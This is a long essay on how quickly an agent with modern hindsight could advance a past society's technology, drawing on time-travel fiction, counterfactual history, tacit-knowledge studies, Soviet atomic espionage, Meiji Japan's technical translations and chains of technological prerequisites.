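# How fast could an agent with present-day knowledge advance a past civilisation's technology?

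## The thought experiment and the choices that define it

One way to study what sets the pace of technology is to imagine an agent with knowledge of later discoveries living in an earlier period, and ask how far and how fast technology there could advance. This hindsight agent may be a person, a group or a machine. The host society is the past civilisation that receives it, with its existing tools, people and institutions. A hindsight agent should be able to compress centuries of progress into decades if the host society mainly lacked knowledge, but much of the delay would remain if it also lacked machine tools, trained workers or any wish to change.

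In June 2008, a marketing professor who read the economist Tyler Cowen's blog asked for survival tips in case he landed in western Europe around the year 1000 with only his clothes and his knowledge. In Marginal Revolution's *Time travel back to 1000 A.D.* (2008), Cowen advised him to say little at first, look for work in the local church and expect to produce very little of value, even after learning the language. Someone who could prove one of Euler's theorems from memory would find nobody able to read the notation. Some commenters were far more hopeful. Alistair Morley discussed trebuchets, crossbows, gunpowder, balloons and camp sanitation, and thought that a visitor who had won over a rich patron could in time field something like a fifteenth-century army. Andrew Lias replied that the period's glass had too many bubbles for a good telescope, and that few modern people could make a crossbow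 with medieval tools.

Cowen and Morley differ mainly over the visitor's position. Cowen's visitor is a stranger looking for a meal, while Morley's has already found a backer, which Morley himself thought the hardest part. A thread on the Straight Dope message board, *How fast could humans advance technologically if knowledge weren't a limiting factor?*, did away with the lone visitor and supposed that people in general had all the knowledge they could use. The posters' estimates still varied widely:

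| Starting point | End point | Estimate | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of nature | Modern life | About 500 years | Each generation of tools has to make the next |
| Stone Age | Twenty-first century | 100 to 150 years | Countries that copy grow faster than countries that invent |
| Neolithic | Spaceflight and genetic engineering | 50 years | A guess, as the poster admitted |
| Roman period | Modern society | A few hundred years | Capital takes time to build up, and crops and cattle take time to breed |
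| About a century ago | Today | 20 years | Factories are slow to build, even from complete plans |

These are amateurs' guesses and carry little weight as forecasts. But they show that two people who both assume the agent has unlimited knowledge can still give estimates that differ by a factor of three to five for roughly the same advance, because one is thinking about tools and the other about growth rates.

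### A short history of the idea

The best-known early treatment is Mark Twain's *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court* (1889). Its hero, head superintendent of an arms factory, takes a blow to the head and wakes in the England of 528. He remembers the date of a total eclipse, and the frightened court takes him for the magician who caused it and makes him the second man in the kingdom. Soon afterwards, he and an assistant make a few bushels of blasting powder and destroy Merlin's tower with it. Even then he concedes that the Church is stronger than he and the king together, and the industrial society he builds ends in war and ruin. Ford Madox Ford's *Ladies Whose Bright Eyes* (1911) is more pessimistic. Its mining engineer finds that he can change little, according to TV Tropes' *Giving Radio to the Romans*, a wiki entry that catalogues stories of this type.

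L. Sprague de Camp's *Lest Darkness Fall* (1939) pays closer attention to method. An archaeologist stranded in sixth-century Italy begins by making brandy, which needs only a still and sells at once. The income helps him set up printing and a line of semaphore towers, but he fails to make working gunpowder. Poul Anderson wrote a sceptical reply, "The Man Who Came Early" (1956), in which lightning sends an American soldier stationed in Iceland back to the Viking age. The soldier has studied engineering, but when he is put to work in a smithy he spoils the iron because he has never used such tools. The ships he proposes don't suit the local waters and harbours, which his hosts know better than he does. He dies in a feud without having changed anything.

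Brian Wang, who writes the technology site NextBigFuture, proposed using the story to estimate how large an advantage an advanced AI would have. His method is to imagine a superior intelligence sent back 20, 30 or 40 years and work out its advantage there. These jumps are short compared with those in the fiction. Someone who goes back 30 years finds electricity, factories, universities and a common language already in place, so Wang's version leaves out most of the obstacles that defeat Anderson's soldier. Whether the estimate applies to AI depends largely on a distinction that the novels seldom draw.

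### Hindsight and capability

Hindsight here means knowledge of results that other people later found. Capability is the ability to find new results from what is known at the time. Twain's hero claims both. He says he learned to make guns, boilers and engines at the factory, and that he can invent a method where none exists. His success in Camelot rests mostly on what he had learned. He admits that in the twentieth century he would be a factory foreman and that any street would hold a hundred better men. His use of the eclipse is an even plainer case of hindsight, since he only remembered the date, which an astronomer could have calculated.

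Between 1880 and 1900, by Mokyr's count in *King Kong and Cold Fusion* (2001), bacteriologists identified a new disease-causing germ about every two years, because Robert Koch's rules for linking a germ to a disease had made the search fairly routine. A visitor to 1870 with a list of those germs would have hindsight, while a physician of 1870 who worked out Koch's rules unaided would show capability. A visitor who brought the rules but not the list would fall between the two. The rules would still be hindsight, but they would raise the capability of everyone who learned them and would remain useful after the visitor had no more particular discoveries to recall.

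A large advantage in the past could therefore come from either knowledge or ability. An average engineer who remembers present-day technology well and a brilliant one with no knowledge of the future might both outpace the people around them, and an observer could not tell which was which from the speed of progress alone.

### What has to be fixed in advance

An estimate means little unless it specifies the era, what the agent carries, its authority and resources, its goal, and how success is measured.

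The further back the agent goes, the more its knowledge exceeds that of its hosts, but the fewer tools, materials and skilled workers it has. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel exactly, or the agent's advantage to grow steadily with distance. A later start may not help a lone visitor much. In a follow-up that Econlib quoted, Cowen thought 1700 would be little easier for him than 1000, because even in London he would struggle to find a patron and would probably earn a subsistence wage.

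The era also limits the years gained, meaning the number of years by which a technology arrives earlier than it did in actual history. If the agent arrives in year *a* and the technology historically arrived in year *d*, the gain cannot exceed *d* − *a*. An agent sent back 20 years can gain at most 20 years on any technology it remembers, and it cannot remember solutions to problems that were still unsolved when it left.

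The agent could have anything from one person's unprepared memory to a library with a staff of specialists. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on Cowen's post, thought that a traveller with a year's warning might have a chance, but that a sudden departure would be close to hopeless. A permanent link to a modern library would help more, but it would not solve every problem. In a TV Tropes scenario set in fourteenth-century England, with an internet connection to the present and the whole kingdom's resources, getting from church bells to digital clocks still takes decades. Shipments of modern machinery would remove most of that delay, but they would also change the question, because the society would be importing its tools instead of learning to make them.

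Authority matters because most large projects need other people's labour. One of Cowen's commenters warned that an inventor without a noble protector would lose the invention to officials and the profits to tax collectors. An analyst can isolate the technical limits by granting the agent a willing king and a full treasury, as Twain nearly does, but must drop that assumption to find out what would really have happened.

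The agent's goal affects what it works on first. An agent who wants to win a war will spend effort on siege engines, while one who wants to preserve learning, like de Camp's archaeologist, will turn early to printing. The same events can also count as a large or small advance depending on how progress is measured. Chemists had made ether for some three centuries before surgeons adopted it as an anaesthetic in the 1840s. An agent who persuaded surgeons to try it in 1746 would advance that technique by a hundred years but barely change the economy's growth rate. A lasting rise in the growth rate, on the other hand, might involve no spectacular early invention and still leave the society far richer by a chosen date. Years gained is therefore a suitable measure for single technologies, while growth rates and the level reached by a given date are suitable for whole societies.

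People also confuse three questions that need different evidence, as the wheelbarrow shows. Mokyr lists it among the devices that a society could have made before anyone thought of them, and medieval Europeans welcomed it once they saw it. The first question is when a wheelbarrow became possible. Its earliest feasible date is when all the physical prerequisites (wheels, axles and boards) first existed, whether or not anyone had thought of it. The second is how fast an informed agent could bring wheelbarrows into general use, which also depends on carpenters, prices and persuasion. The third is what either answer implies about a future AI. It needs separate evidence because such a system would spend much of its time on problems that nobody has yet solved.

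### Rules for changing the past

Historians call a statement about what would have happened a counterfactual, and they have argued at length over which ones deserve attention. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), and *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (Virmajoki 2020) discusses each. Anyone proposing a counterfactual should state exactly what changes and what is supposed to follow; connect the two with principles that fit with one another and with the change; alter as few established facts as possible; respect well-supported theory; respect well-supported statistics; and draw out implications that other evidence could test.

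The thought experiment seems to break the minimal-rewrite rule, which calls for altering few facts, because a modern engineer at a medieval court is hardly less strange than the rule's standard target, a Napoleon with missiles. Virmajoki denies that the rule is universal, on the grounds that if a change in one thing would have changed another, the first helps to explain the second, however far-fetched the change. The rule is still useful in practice, since history offers few comparable cases against which to check a wild supposition. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, distinguishes plausible-world counterfactuals, which could have come about through some small accident, from miracle counterfactuals, which could not but still help to test an explanation. The hindsight agent is a miracle by this standard. The sensible course is to allow only that miracle, so that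 after the agent arrives, ores, harvests, guilds and kings behave as they did in the period.

Lebow's example of the Black Death shows how easily a thought experiment can come to depend on extra miracles. Some historians have argued that prompt public health measures could have saved many lives in the fourteenth century. Lebow objects that the authorities would have had to know that human action could affect the spread of disease, and would also have needed the power and the will to restrict trade and travel against the wishes of rich merchants. A hindsight agent supplies the knowledge but not the power, so an estimate of lives saved that rests on an unstated assumption of obedience changes the society as well as what it knows.

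A subtler mistake is to suppose a change that doesn't fit with the rest of the period. Tetlock and Belkin call this fit "cotenability". The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the nineteenth-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways, in part because people would have had reason to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. Jon Elster replied, in Lebow's account, that a society able to produce cars would almost certainly have produced railways too. Virmajoki is less troubled, because we can remove the railways with a narrow change and keep our theories about everything else. Elster's objection still matters for the hindsight agent, because medieval smiths precise enough to bore a steam cylinder would probably already have been using that precision to make other things.

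Later events can undo an invention's effects. Lebow cites a counterfactual study by Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker of a successful Spanish landing in England in 1588. They expected that success to be undone fairly soon, as a weaker king struggled to hold an overstretched empire. An agent's work could fade in the same way after its death, so counting how many years earlier an invention is first demonstrated may overstate the lasting gain.

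### Mokyr's counterfactuals for technology

The economic historian Joel Mokyr applied counterfactual reasoning to inventions. Schatzberg (2014), in *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology*, regards it as an essential tool for historians of technology, partly because it guards against the belief that things had to turn out as they did. Sociologists such as Robert Merton defended that belief by pointing to the many inventions that several people made independently, which they took as a sign that somebody would always have made them. Mokyr answers that such cases show only that an invention was likely given what people then knew, and leave open how likely people were to acquire that knowledge.

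Mokyr sorts techniques into nested sets. The potential techniques of a period are those within its technical powers. The feasible ones are those that somebody has also imagined, with enough knowledge to write full instructions. The realisable ones are those that the society can carry out on a useful scale, and the actual ones are those in use. Pascal and Leibniz designed calculating machines that the craftsmen of their day could not make well enough, so Mokyr counts the machines as feasible but not realisable. A hindsight agent is quickest at turning potential techniques into feasible ones, since making them realisable and then actual takes skilled workers, materials and consent.

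The same point has a simple mathematical form. Write T for the appearance of a technique and S for the knowledge on which it rests. Then

P(T) = P(T | S) × P(S) + P(T | not S) × P(not S).

If the agent supplies the knowledge and people accept it, P(S) becomes 1 and only P(T | S) is left, the chance that a society with the knowledge turns it into a working technique. Even when each step is likely, the chance of completing them all falls as the sequence gets longer. Mokyr calculates that ten steps, each with a 95 percent chance of following from the last, have a joint chance of about 60 percent. In Lebow's example, five steps at even odds have a joint chance of about 3 percent. An agent that knows the answers can raise the odds of discovery at every step, but it can raise the odds of building and adopting a technique only as far as it can also teach and persuade people.

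Mokyr also warns of hindsight bias, the tendency to find what happened more plausible than what did not. The electromagnetic telegraph, for example, depended on Hans Oersted's observation in 1819 that a current deflects a compass needle, and his experiment needed the battery, then about 20 years old. Without Oersted, inventors might have persisted with telegraphs that used the chemical effects of a current. Claude Chappe's semaphore system needed no battery at all, and in good conditions it could pass a signal from Paris to Toulon in 12 minutes, compared with two days for a rider. An agent who arrived in 1700 and wanted fast messages would therefore do better to build signal towers than to start with the battery. An analyst who counted only the years until the electric telegraph would miss most of the gain.

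## What knowledge can be carried, and how much each kind helps

An unprepared traveller can draw only on their own memory, and most people remember less about machines than they think. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, and then to write out step by step how four of them work. People lowered their ratings after trying. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people also overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes.

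Ratings measure confidence, though, and a stranded traveller needs the knowledge itself. In *The Science of Cycology*, Lawson tested people's knowledge of the bicycle directly by asking them to add the missing frame, pedals and chain to an unfinished sketch. She counted only mistakes that would seriously impair the bicycle: a frame that joins the two wheels, so that the rider cannot steer; pedals that cannot drive the chain; and a chain that does not run round the pedals and the back wheel. The table gives the share of drawings with each mistake.

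| Group | People | Frame | Pedals | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cyclists | 64 | 13% | 9% | 44% |
| Non-cyclists told to think about what each part does | 94 | 23% | 11% | 50% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| Non-cyclists with a real bicycle in view | 58 | 2% | 3% | 12% |

Nearly all the students and parents in her tests had learnt to ride as children. People made many of the same errors when they only had to pick the right picture out of four, so poor drawing does not explain the errors. A hint about function did not help, but having a real bicycle in the room brought non-cyclists close to the level of regular riders. Taking a bicycle along would therefore help most travellers more than a lifetime of seeing bicycles.

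The researcher Katja Grace used the same example to ask what a modern person could do in the year 1200. She argued that present-day society has complicated technology because specialists divide the knowledge among themselves, so few people understand any given piece of it. A bicycle enthusiast sent back alone could perhaps demonstrate the idea in wood, cast iron and leather with help from local craftsmen, but would have no machines for making the parts and probably no idea how such machines work. Grace was also unsure that anyone would pay to ride the result.

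She then imagined the whole population of 2020 going back. Together they would know how to make modern goods with modern tools, but perhaps not how to make modern tools starting with those of 1200. Each generation teaches the methods it uses and stops teaching older ones, so perhaps nobody remembers the steps in between.

One reader replied that five minutes of drawing shows little about what a person could work out in a day or two of experiment, and agreed to bet a doubter $500 on it. He has a good case for the bicycle's layout. A chain that ran round both wheels would have to stretch whenever the rider turned, so anyone who built one would find the mistake at the first corner. Trial and error works well on faults that show up quickly and with little effort. It works less well on ball bearings, which are hidden in the hub and which a medieval smith would struggle to make round enough. Others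 objected that historians and archaeologists still know many of the old methods, including how to smelt bronze. A group chosen and prepared for the journey could therefore close much of Grace's gap, though a random individual could not.

### One laser, four kinds of knowledge

Knowing a technology can mean knowing that it is possible, why it works, or how to make it, or having the practised skill to make it. Mokyr distinguishes more broadly between propositional knowledge, about how nature works, and prescriptive knowledge, about how to change it. Propositional knowledge includes plain facts as well as scientific laws, and prescriptive knowledge ranges from recipes to ways of breeding cattle. An explanation of why a device works is propositional. Instructions and skill are both prescriptive, but instructions are codified, so a stranger can read and follow them, while skill is largely tacit.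 Tacit knowledge, a term from the chemist Michael Polanyi, is what people learn by practice or from a practitioner and find hard to put into words. The fact that something can be done is also propositional, but it needs separate treatment because it is so short and can change so much.

The sociologist Harry Collins's study of one device shows all four. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories that the technique had come from.

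In the late 1960s many laboratories wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure, but hardly any got above half an atmosphere. A Canadian defence laboratory had succeeded early in 1968, despite assurances that the principle could not work, and kept the result secret for two years. Most British scientists learned that it was possible from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970.

The explanation of why the laser works is fairly simple. An electrical discharge in dense gas tends to collapse into an arc, but it has to spread evenly for the laser to work. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to build up, and sent the discharge across the tube instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. But they did not understand everything they built. An improved version came about by accident from attempts to fix the first, and one of the people who worked on it told Collins that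 he had four conflicting theories of it.

A journal article published instructions for building the TEA laser in June 1970, and a considerable literature followed. Several laboratories tried to build the laser from these publications, but by the time Collins wrote, he had met nobody who had succeeded with written sources alone. Every laboratory that learned the technique had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. Advice from a go-between who had never built the laser was not enough.

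But someone who had already built the simplest model could make another in a few days. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained part of what such people knew. The circuit diagram shows a capacitor joined to the upper electrode, but not where to put it. A newcomer would probably set this large, heavy component on the bench. The lead then had to be long, which gave it too much inductance (opposition to sudden changes in current) for the laser to fire. People who had visited a working laboratory had seen the capacitor held up close to the electrode in a metal frame, and they built a frame too.

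This is an unusually clean test of skill, because the learners were professional physicists and the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, much of it for things that any laser laboratory owned. It is a less fair test of written instructions, because the laboratories were competing and held things back. One of the Canadians told Collins that an article should contain enough to show that the work had succeeded, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Personal contact could also mislead. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. A British group found this impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000 over it. Another British group had complete success with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, as did an American laboratory that used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

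Around 1970, the length of the lead was tacit knowledge mainly because few people had noticed that it mattered. Fifty years later, Collins could explain it in two sentences. An agent with hindsight might therefore carry, in written form, a good deal that the first makers knew only as habit, provided someone had since identified and recorded it.

Written reports don't always enable others to repeat an experiment. Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how slowly its vibrations die away. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how Western groups needed years to repeat the measurements, which were by then two decades old. Part of the difficulty was greasing a thread used in the experiment. According to an editorial in Nature, the Western researchers struggled with various lubricants before they realised that one of the Russians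 sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Collins suggested that a small addition to the usual experimental report would help others to repeat such work, but few reports from the past contain one.

A practitioner can do a great deal with willing helpers and a few vital parts. In 1521 Hernán Cortés attacked the Aztec capital with a fleet that his Tlaxcalan allies had built under a single skilled shipwright, Martín López. López had salvaged the most important fittings from the ships that had brought the Spaniards to Mexico. Someone who had only read about shipbuilding, and had no fittings, would have been much less useful.

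### When theory began to help practice

Mokyr argues that theory and craft did little for each other through most of history, and that lasting growth began only when each started to improve the other in the eighteenth century. Koschnick (2026) ran the first statistical test of this claim in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, using about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Titles of the time were about 55 words long and read like short abstracts. He identified 6,266 propositional works (physics, astronomy, mathematics, chemistry and encyclopaedias) and 4,784 prescriptive ones (technical manuals, navigation, scientific instruments and patents).

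Koschnick used a language model trained mostly on early modern text to measure how alike any two titles were, and computed two ratios for each:

innovation = similarity to the next 20 years of its field ÷ similarity to its field's past

spillover received = similarity to the last 20 years of the other kind of knowledge ÷ the same similarity for its closest predecessors in its own field

A title scores high on innovation when later works resemble it more than earlier works did. A book on dyeing would score high on spillover if it resembled recent works on chemistry more than earlier books on dyeing had. Koschnick then asked whether titles with more spillover were also more innovative, after allowing for differences between subjects and between years.

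Before 1720, practical works that drew more on theory were less innovative. The relation turned positive in 1740–1759, and by 1760–1779 a doubling of spillover from theory went with 10.6 percent more innovation. In the other direction, from practice to theory, there was no clear relation until 1740, and the figure for 1760–1779 was 8.3 percent. Koschnick repeated the analysis with spillovers from every other subject in the catalogue, from poetry to law, and none gave as large a coefficient for 1760–1779. He calls these results associations between texts. He also found no significant effect for textile patents, which makes it harder to credit theory with the most famous industry of the Industrial Revolution.

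There is no reason to expect the early negative figures to apply to a hindsight agent with correct theory, because much of the theory of the time was wrong. People who believed that nature abhors a vacuum expected a suction pump to raise water to any height, but it failed above ten metres. Builders who enlarged a ship or a bridge in simple proportion often got one that broke. The host society would still need the means to use the agent's theory. In Koschnick's data, theory did more for practical works that were also concerned with precise measurement, and authors who belonged to the Royal Society or had been to university were more likely to draw on other fields. In 1600 an agent could explain air pressure to a pump-maker in an afternoon and save him from building pumps that can't work. To build a good steam engine, the pump-maker would also need accurately bored cylinders, which the explanation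 would not provide.

### What one sentence could change

The knowledge that something is possible takes seconds to pass on, and the blogger Dynomight argues that it can be worth more than the details of how to do it. In Dynomight's example, the Romans destroy Carthage in 146 BC and find a chest of gold in a basement, labelled as coming from an island in the middle of the Atlantic. They had never bothered to explore the open ocean, which seemed to hold only death. The chest gives them a reason to explore it, and they might plausibly learn to build great ships and go looking for the island, even though the label contains no advice on shipbuilding.

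In Dynomight's more serious example, civilisation collapses, and a thousand years later people have regained the technology of 2005. They remember only one sentence about the earlier age's language models: about 10²¹ arithmetic operations are enough to train a statistical model on huge amounts of text so that it generates useful text. Dynomight estimates that GPT-2, an early large language model, required roughly this many operations, and that the largest supercomputer of 2005 could have done them in about six weeks. He thinks it debatable whether these people would build such models with 2005 computers or wait for something better, but he expects them to build them sooner than people did in reality.

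The argument rests on how language models came about. Around 2000 they were not very good, and nobody knew how to improve them, how much money and time that would take, or how good they could become. As computing got cheaper, researchers tried larger experiments. Promising results drew in more people with more ideas, which led to better results and more money. Each round of work had to attract the funding for the next. By contrast, when the United States decided in 1961 to land on the moon, engineers knew the physics and could plan a course to a distant goal, and the government could justify the expense in advance. The sentence would have made the development of language models a little more like the moon landing. Dynomight concludes that an AI company gives more away to its rivals by a demonstration than by leaking its methods.

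It is unclear how much work the sentence would save, because it leaves out the transformer architecture, the Adam optimisation algorithm, modern tokenisers and other methods that Dynomight lists as unknown in 2005. Researchers would have had to discover these methods or work without them, and each full-scale attempt would have occupied the world's best computer for weeks. One of his readers also wondered whether anyone could have gathered enough text, since GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes from more than eight million documents.

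A stranger's sentence is also harder to believe than the gold the Romans had in their hands, because he can offer only his word. But this sentence states how much compute is needed, which makes it much more useful than a vague prophecy that machines will one day write. Researchers who had failed with a thousandth of that amount would have a reason to continue, while researchers without the figure would conclude that the approach was hopeless.

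The TEA laser gives the argument some support. Eighteen months after the *New Scientist* note, seven British laboratories had built or were building one. However, one of them, and a laboratory in France, had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with the double-discharge version, so the news did not start all the work. The news showed people where to put their effort, but to get a working laser they still had to learn the rest from someone who had built one.

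### Stolen plans and a captured bomber

With the atomic bomb, the details leaked as well, through several Soviet intelligence sources inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) identifies the fourth as Oscar Seborer, who passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb 49 months after the first American test.

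Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, wrote that espionage had given his side guidelines for research and let it skip many laborious stages. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports that the historian David Holloway believes the secrets saved months or even years. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years. If two years is right, the Soviet test would have come in August 1951 without espionage, 73 months after the American one, so espionage shortened the interval by about a third.

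Forecasts made at the time seem to support the same conclusion. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 assessment that weighed scientific talent, technical ability, incentives and access to uranium, and predicted that a rival would have a bomb in five years, around 1951. This matches Holloway's upper range but is weak evidence for it, because the forecasters may have underrated Soviet industry. The forecasts were also very uncertain. In 1948 the physicist Arthur Compton, who had directed one of the project's main laboratories, expected the Soviets to need until at least 1952 and said he would not be surprised if they took until 1970.

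The spies could supply only part of what the project needed. Ord (2022) breaks the bomb down into its prerequisites, and lists understanding a material separately from acquiring it. To build a graphite reactor, for example, a country has to understand graphite, acquire graphite and acquire natural uranium. He grades the steps from easy, which almost any major power could manage in less than a year, up to extreme, which means many years of world science or the largest industrial project ever undertaken. Stolen reports could reduce the time needed to understand the materials, but the Soviet Union still had to obtain uranium and build its own reactors and factories with its own physicists and engineers.

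The American designs also could not have saved many years, because they were at most a few years ahead of Soviet work. So the case shows how much a short lead in knowledge helps a country that already has first-rate scientists and heavy industry. It is weak evidence about a lead of a century, or about a country without such scientists and industry.

The Soviet Union also copied a machine from a physical example. In 1944, three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East. Stalin kept them, and in 1945 he ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to make a copy. Tupolev's engineers took one bomber apart and measured it piece by piece. Their version, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, about two years after the order.

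The three complete bombers settled every question of layout and size, much as the real bicycle did for Lawson's volunteers, but they revealed less about manufacture. American mills rolled aluminium sheet in fractions of an inch and Soviet mills in metric thicknesses, so Tupolev's engineers had to recalculate strength and weight throughout the airframe. They fitted Soviet engines descended from an American design that the Soviet Union had made under licence in the 1930s. Soviet factories had also just built tens of thousands of combat aircraft during the war. In the Russia of 1900, the same three bombers would have proved that such flight was possible and probably stimulated aeronautics greatly, but no factory could have made the engines.

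### Japan and the translated manuals

Nineteenth-century Japan received all four kinds of knowledge on a national scale. In 1854 an American mission brought a working locomotive, a telegraph and cameras to show to the country, which had been largely closed for two centuries. The demonstration seems to have had little effect in the next few years. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, counted new Japanese words as a rough sign of new ideas and found that people still coined about 100 a year.

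The obstacle was partly the language. Japanese had no words for steam engines or telegraphs, and each translator would have had to invent them and hope others chose the same ones. So the government set up an Institute of Barbarian Books to produce English–Japanese dictionaries. Its translators made new terms, such as *denshin* ("electric message") for the telegraph, from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew. The first dictionary appeared in 1862, with a wider printing in 1866, and the rate of new words rose to about 500 a year. The rate passed 1,000 a year after a much larger dictionary appeared in 1871.

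Translators had put only eight Western technical works into Japanese between 1500 and 1860, but by 1900 the total was 608. Of the translators whose careers Juhász and colleagues could trace, 74 percent were government employees, perhaps because a private translator could not stop others from paraphrasing the work. Japan's national library had 706 technical books in Japanese in 1880, including both original works and translations. By 1890 it had 2,823, more than any European language except English and French had in 1870.

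The founding of Japan's first cotton mill illustrates what it was like to work without these aids. Ishikawa Masatatsu, technical adviser to a local lord, could read Dutch but not English. The lord had an English book on cotton spinning, and translating it into Dutch took a year. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord hired Ishikawa.

To find out whether the books made a difference, Juhász and colleagues needed to know which industries had most to learn from them. They collected 460 nineteenth-century English technical books, covering industries from textile yarn to lead, and compared the wording with that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. If P is the list of weighted word frequencies in the patents and M the corresponding list for an industry's manuals, their measure of British patent relevance is

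relevance = (P · M) ÷ (|P| × |M|),

which comes to 1 when the two use words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. Textile yarn scored 0.146 and lead 0.007. The advantage of this measure is that it takes no account of what the Japanese chose to translate, so officials who favoured promising industries could not have influenced it. The researchers then compared the scores with export growth between the early 1880s and 1910, in 93 industries and 37 countries or regions.

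In Japan, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster, and productivity 1.2 points faster, in industries whose relevance score was one standard deviation higher. In the other regions combined, exports of high-scoring industries grew more slowly than those of other industries. Places that spoke English, French, German or Italian, the languages of 84 percent of the world's technical books in 1870, did better than other regions outside Japan by about 8 points. The timing fits too, since the link between relevance and growth appeared in Japan only after 1890, when the books were available. Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883 and about 60 percent from 1896.

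An effect of 12 points a year is very large and calls for some caution. Differences in patent relevance account for only about 11 percent of the variation in export growth among the 71 Japanese industries in the sample, so other factors explain most of it. The advantage of the four well-supplied languages is also mostly relative, since it raises the association for their regions from negative to barely above zero.

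The bigger difficulty is that Japan brought in teachers and trained its own people as well as acquiring books. A Japanese purchasing agent had advised his government to bring home "a live machine" (an instructor) as well as a dead one. The government later hired 2,400 foreigners, who gave 9,506 person-years of training and advice. Paying them took about 2 percent of public spending in 1876. Henry Dyer, a Scottish engineer, ran the new engineering college, where students learned in English from British manuals and spent long periods in mines and companies. In 1871 the government sent about a hundred officials and students abroad for two years. By 1890 more than nine in ten boys were enrolled in elementary school. A land tax introduced in 1873 helped to pay for these efforts.

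Japanese firms could also buy machines they could not yet make. Several large cotton mills trained their workers from translated catalogues and instructions of Platt Brothers, the English maker of textile machinery. The industries with the most to learn from British patents also had the most to gain from British machines, so fast growth in their statistics could reflect translated knowledge, imported machinery or both.

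Juhász and colleagues answer that many of the other reforms came too early to explain a change in the 1880s. The hiring of foreigners, for example, had peaked by 1875. This is a fair argument against any policy with an immediate effect, but a weaker one against training, since a student of 1873 might not have been running a mill until 1885. In the 1890s, mills that employed a college-educated engineer used different mixtures of cotton, had more spindles and earned higher returns, although this may be because better mills could afford an engineer. Juhász and colleagues describe access to technical knowledge as necessary but not sufficient. The comparison with other countries supports at least that much, since many places could buy British machines but few had a technical literature that their people could read.

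For a hindsight agent with a whole library, the dates may be the most useful part of this history. Japan's manufactured exports began to rise only after 1883, some twenty years after the first dictionary came out in 1862, even though the government wanted the knowledge and there were foreign instructors for hire and working machines for sale.

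## Prerequisites: which inventions could have come earlier

Japan could buy the machines that its translated manuals described. An agent in an earlier century would have to get local people to make each machine, and they would need other tools and materials first. Technology therefore forms a network, with an arrow from each item to the items that depend on it. No item can depend on a later one, so the arrows never form a loop.

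The network gives a way to work out the earliest feasible date. If D(i) is the year in which technology i actually appeared, then

E(i) = the latest D(j) among the physical prerequisites j of i,

and the gap is D(i) − E(i). An hourglass, for example, needs sand and blown glass, which craftsmen in the Middle East developed about 2,000 years ago. Yet the earliest evidence of one is an Italian painting of 1338, according to Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*, in which the writer Étienne Fortier-Dubois describes his attempt to chart the whole history of technology. The gap is about 1,300 years, unless earlier hourglasses broke and left no trace.

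The gap is the most that knowledge alone could have gained for that one invention, provided its prerequisites arrive when they did in history. But an agent who arrives early enough can hurry the prerequisites too. The limit then comes from applying the same rule to each of them in turn:

F(i) = b(i) + the latest F(j) among the physical prerequisites j of i,

where b(i) is the time it takes to make i once everything it needs is ready. A long chain can therefore offer a much larger gain than its last link suggests.

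### From the battery to the electronic computer

The chain that led to the first electronic computer took almost a century and a half.

| Step | Date | Main ingredients | Missing until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 1800 | Two metals and salt water | An idea |
| Magnetic effect of a current | 1820 | Battery, wire, compass needle | An instrument: the battery |
| Hand-cranked generator | 1832 | Magnet, iron, copper wire | An idea: induction, discovered in 1831 |
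| High vacuum | 1855–65 | Glass tubing and mercury | An instrument: the mercury pump |
| Self-exciting dynamo | 1866–67 | Iron and copper wire | An idea |
| Practical light bulb | 1879 | High vacuum, carbon thread, platinum wire | A good vacuum and a lasting filament |
| Diode | 1904 | Light bulb with an extra metal plate | An idea, once radio gave it a use |
| Amplifying tube | 1907 | Diode with a wire grid | An idea |
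| Electronic computer | 1945 | Over 17,000 tubes | Money, and perhaps reliable tubes |

An agent who already knew about induction, the fact that a magnet moving near a coil drives a current through it, could build a generator without first inventing the battery. Physicists needed the battery because Oersted's compass experiment, which led them to induction, depended on it. The generator itself needs a magnet, some iron and a long copper wire wrapped in thread, which medieval craftsmen could have supplied. One poster in *The tech tree of reality* (2023), a thread on a gaming forum, thought people could have discovered electric motors as soon as they had copper. That is probably too early, since drawing long, even wire is a specialist's job, but the generator could still have come several centuries earlier than it did.

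But a medieval generator would have had little to power. Electric light needs a bulb with almost no air in it, and the piston pumps of the seventeenth century left too much. Mercury pumps, developed two centuries later, could remove enough. In Hermann Sprengel's version, drops of mercury fall down a narrow glass tube and carry trapped air away with them. Evangelista Torricelli was already filling glass tubes with mercury in 1643, so the main thing missing seems to have been the idea for the pump.

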